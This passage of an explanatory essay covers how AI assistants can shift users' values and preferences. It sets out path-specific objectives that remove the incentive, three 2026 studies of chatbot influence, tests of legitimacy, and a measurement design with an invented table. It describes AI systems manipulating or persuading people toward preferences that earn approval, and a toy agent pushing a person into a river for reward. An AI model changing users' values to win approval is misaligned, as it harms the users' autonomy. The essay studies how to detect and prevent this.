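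For real people, the nearest equivalent is to take the system away from some of them at random. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment that did this with Facebook before the 2018 US election. People who lost access followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

### Removing the incentive

A developer can also leave preferences free to change but stop rewarding the AI for changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. The main example is users' preferences. The method scores each action by its effect on the reward, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part. To calculate the score, the developer assumes that the delicate part develops as it would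 have under some default action.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get the 10 points. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

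In the job advice example, the method would score the assistant's later answers by the priorities the woman would have had if she had received a default answer, such as a neutral list of considerations. Persuading her to care less about her father would then bring no extra reward in later conversations. The developer would have to use a model to predict those priorities, because experiments alone generally can't isolate such effects once they extend over several steps.

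An AI can still change people's preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. The method is safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that an AI with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do so harmfully. They hypothesized that political beliefs might be fairly stable.

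### Three studies of people

Experiments from 2026 suggest that some preferences change easily. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans wrote advice for strangers facing real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Some participants discussed the second of three dilemmas for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The others instead read a fixed list of considerations written by the same models.

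People who had a conversation shifted from social values towards personal ones, such as achievement, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than people who read the list (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations). The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. This looks more like a change in what people were thinking about than a lasting change in what they value, but someone could still accept a job before the change fades.

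In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a longer-lasting effect from a chatbot instructed to persuade. It discussed four moral scenarios with each of 53 people. For four other scenarios, a neutral chatbot talked with them about unrelated things. People rated the scenarios on a nine-point scale of immorality. Where the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed.

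The study's design is a reason for caution. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would look like persuasion in both directions. The neutral average mixes high and low ratings, so the drift could cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. The participants were also few and mostly young. The study shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade, but it isn't evidence that training on approval teaches chatbots to persuade.

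In the third study, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people about a commercially important preference, whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. The shift occurred even among people who had originally preferred a human.

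Some of this change is probably learning. People found the AI more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, which is a reasonable basis for changing a choice. In a separate 28-day trial with 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal. Familiarity with the chatbot alone therefore can't explain the change, but learning how well it handles personal matters still could.

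A developer could not have found these changes by looking at ratings. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's opinions of the models didn't predict who changed. Participants in the study by Teng and colleagues found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. People who had wanted to talk to a human but got an AI rated their conversations little or no better than people who talked to a human did, yet they became more likely to choose an AI.

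### When is a change legitimate?

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, whatever the new values are. Suppose a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for weeks and comes to love it. A woman also comes to love jazz, but because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure. Only the man steered the process and could have stopped at any time.

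Prior consent is the simplest test of legitimacy, and it protects Bob, who would refuse. It also rules out nudging Diana, unless she agreed on a day when she had more energy. But it can bind people to decisions they have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order a burger. Holding her to her earlier instruction may be kind if she has given up on her health after a bad week, but it is absurd if her doctor has since told her that the diet was unnecessary. Paul also points out that nobody can fully understand in advance what it is like to have different values.

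Diana later thanks her trainer, so the change in her passes the test of later endorsement, but so does Bob's conversion. More thorough manipulation makes endorsement more certain, so a developer should never rely on this test alone. The test is still useful when a person regrets a change, because regret is good evidence against the change.

Another possibility is to allow only changes that come from reasons the person can inspect. This excludes the cult's drugs and any secret instruction to persuade. But it also excludes the change in the man at the concerts, who learned to love jazz by listening, not from an argument. The test also allows a one-sided selection of good reasons. The participants who talked to a model about a dilemma could read every consideration in its replies, and their priorities still changed.

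Freedom to leave comes closest to Ammann's view, which stresses self-determination and the ability to change course. This test works well for the cult, but less well for a recommender that feeds someone jazz videos until they are obsessed, a case she considers ambiguous. The person can close the app, but the videos may have weakened their desire to. The test is also too strict for a child who has to go to school and learns to love reading there.

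Each of the four tests gets some of these cases wrong, but they fail on different cases, so a developer can use all four. A fitness coach or tutor is meant to change the user, who can agree beforehand to a particular kind of change, with a date to review it and an easy way to stop. When an assistant gives career advice, nobody has asked it for new priorities, so the developer should treat any shift in them as a side effect to measure and explain.

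### Before, after and compared with whom

The developer has to start measuring what people want before they talk to the model. It can ask people facing a similar decision to divide 100 points among the things that matter to them, such as pay, career and family. The model shouldn't see the answers, because it would learn from them what it needs to change.

Suppose 300 people divide the points this way, and the developer then randomly assigns them to talk to the assistant, read a plain page with the same facts, or do neither. All three groups then divide the points again. The third group is included because answering such questions can itself make people reconsider.

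| Group | Points for family before | Points for family after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the assistant | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Read the facts | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Neither | 40 | 39 | −1 |

In this invented example, the facts account for a drop of 3 points and the conversation for another 8, which disclosure can't explain. Those 8 points might come from flattery, emphasis or a good question that made people think, so someone has to read the conversations. The page should contain the facts that came up in them, or the effect of extra information will be counted as influence.

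An assistant could leave the average at 40 while making ambitious people more ambitious and devoted children more devoted. The developer should therefore also check whether individuals moved further, in either direction, than those in the other groups. The groups also need to be fairly large, because by a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people per group, and a shift of 0.2 takes about 400. Asking the questions again some weeks later would show whether a change was lasting or just a passing mood.

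To test whether the shift affects approval, the developer can recruit people who never talked to the assistant but whose answers resembled the users' original ones, and show them the same advice with all the material facts. If 80% of users approve of the advice and only 45% of these people do, much of the users' approval probably depends on the change in priorities. Diana's trainer would fail this check too, so failing it is a reason to ask the four questions about legitimacy but doesn't settle them. If the users neither asked for the change nor had a fair chance to notice and resist it, the developer should leave their ratings out of training, because training on those ratings would teach the model to change future users in the same way.
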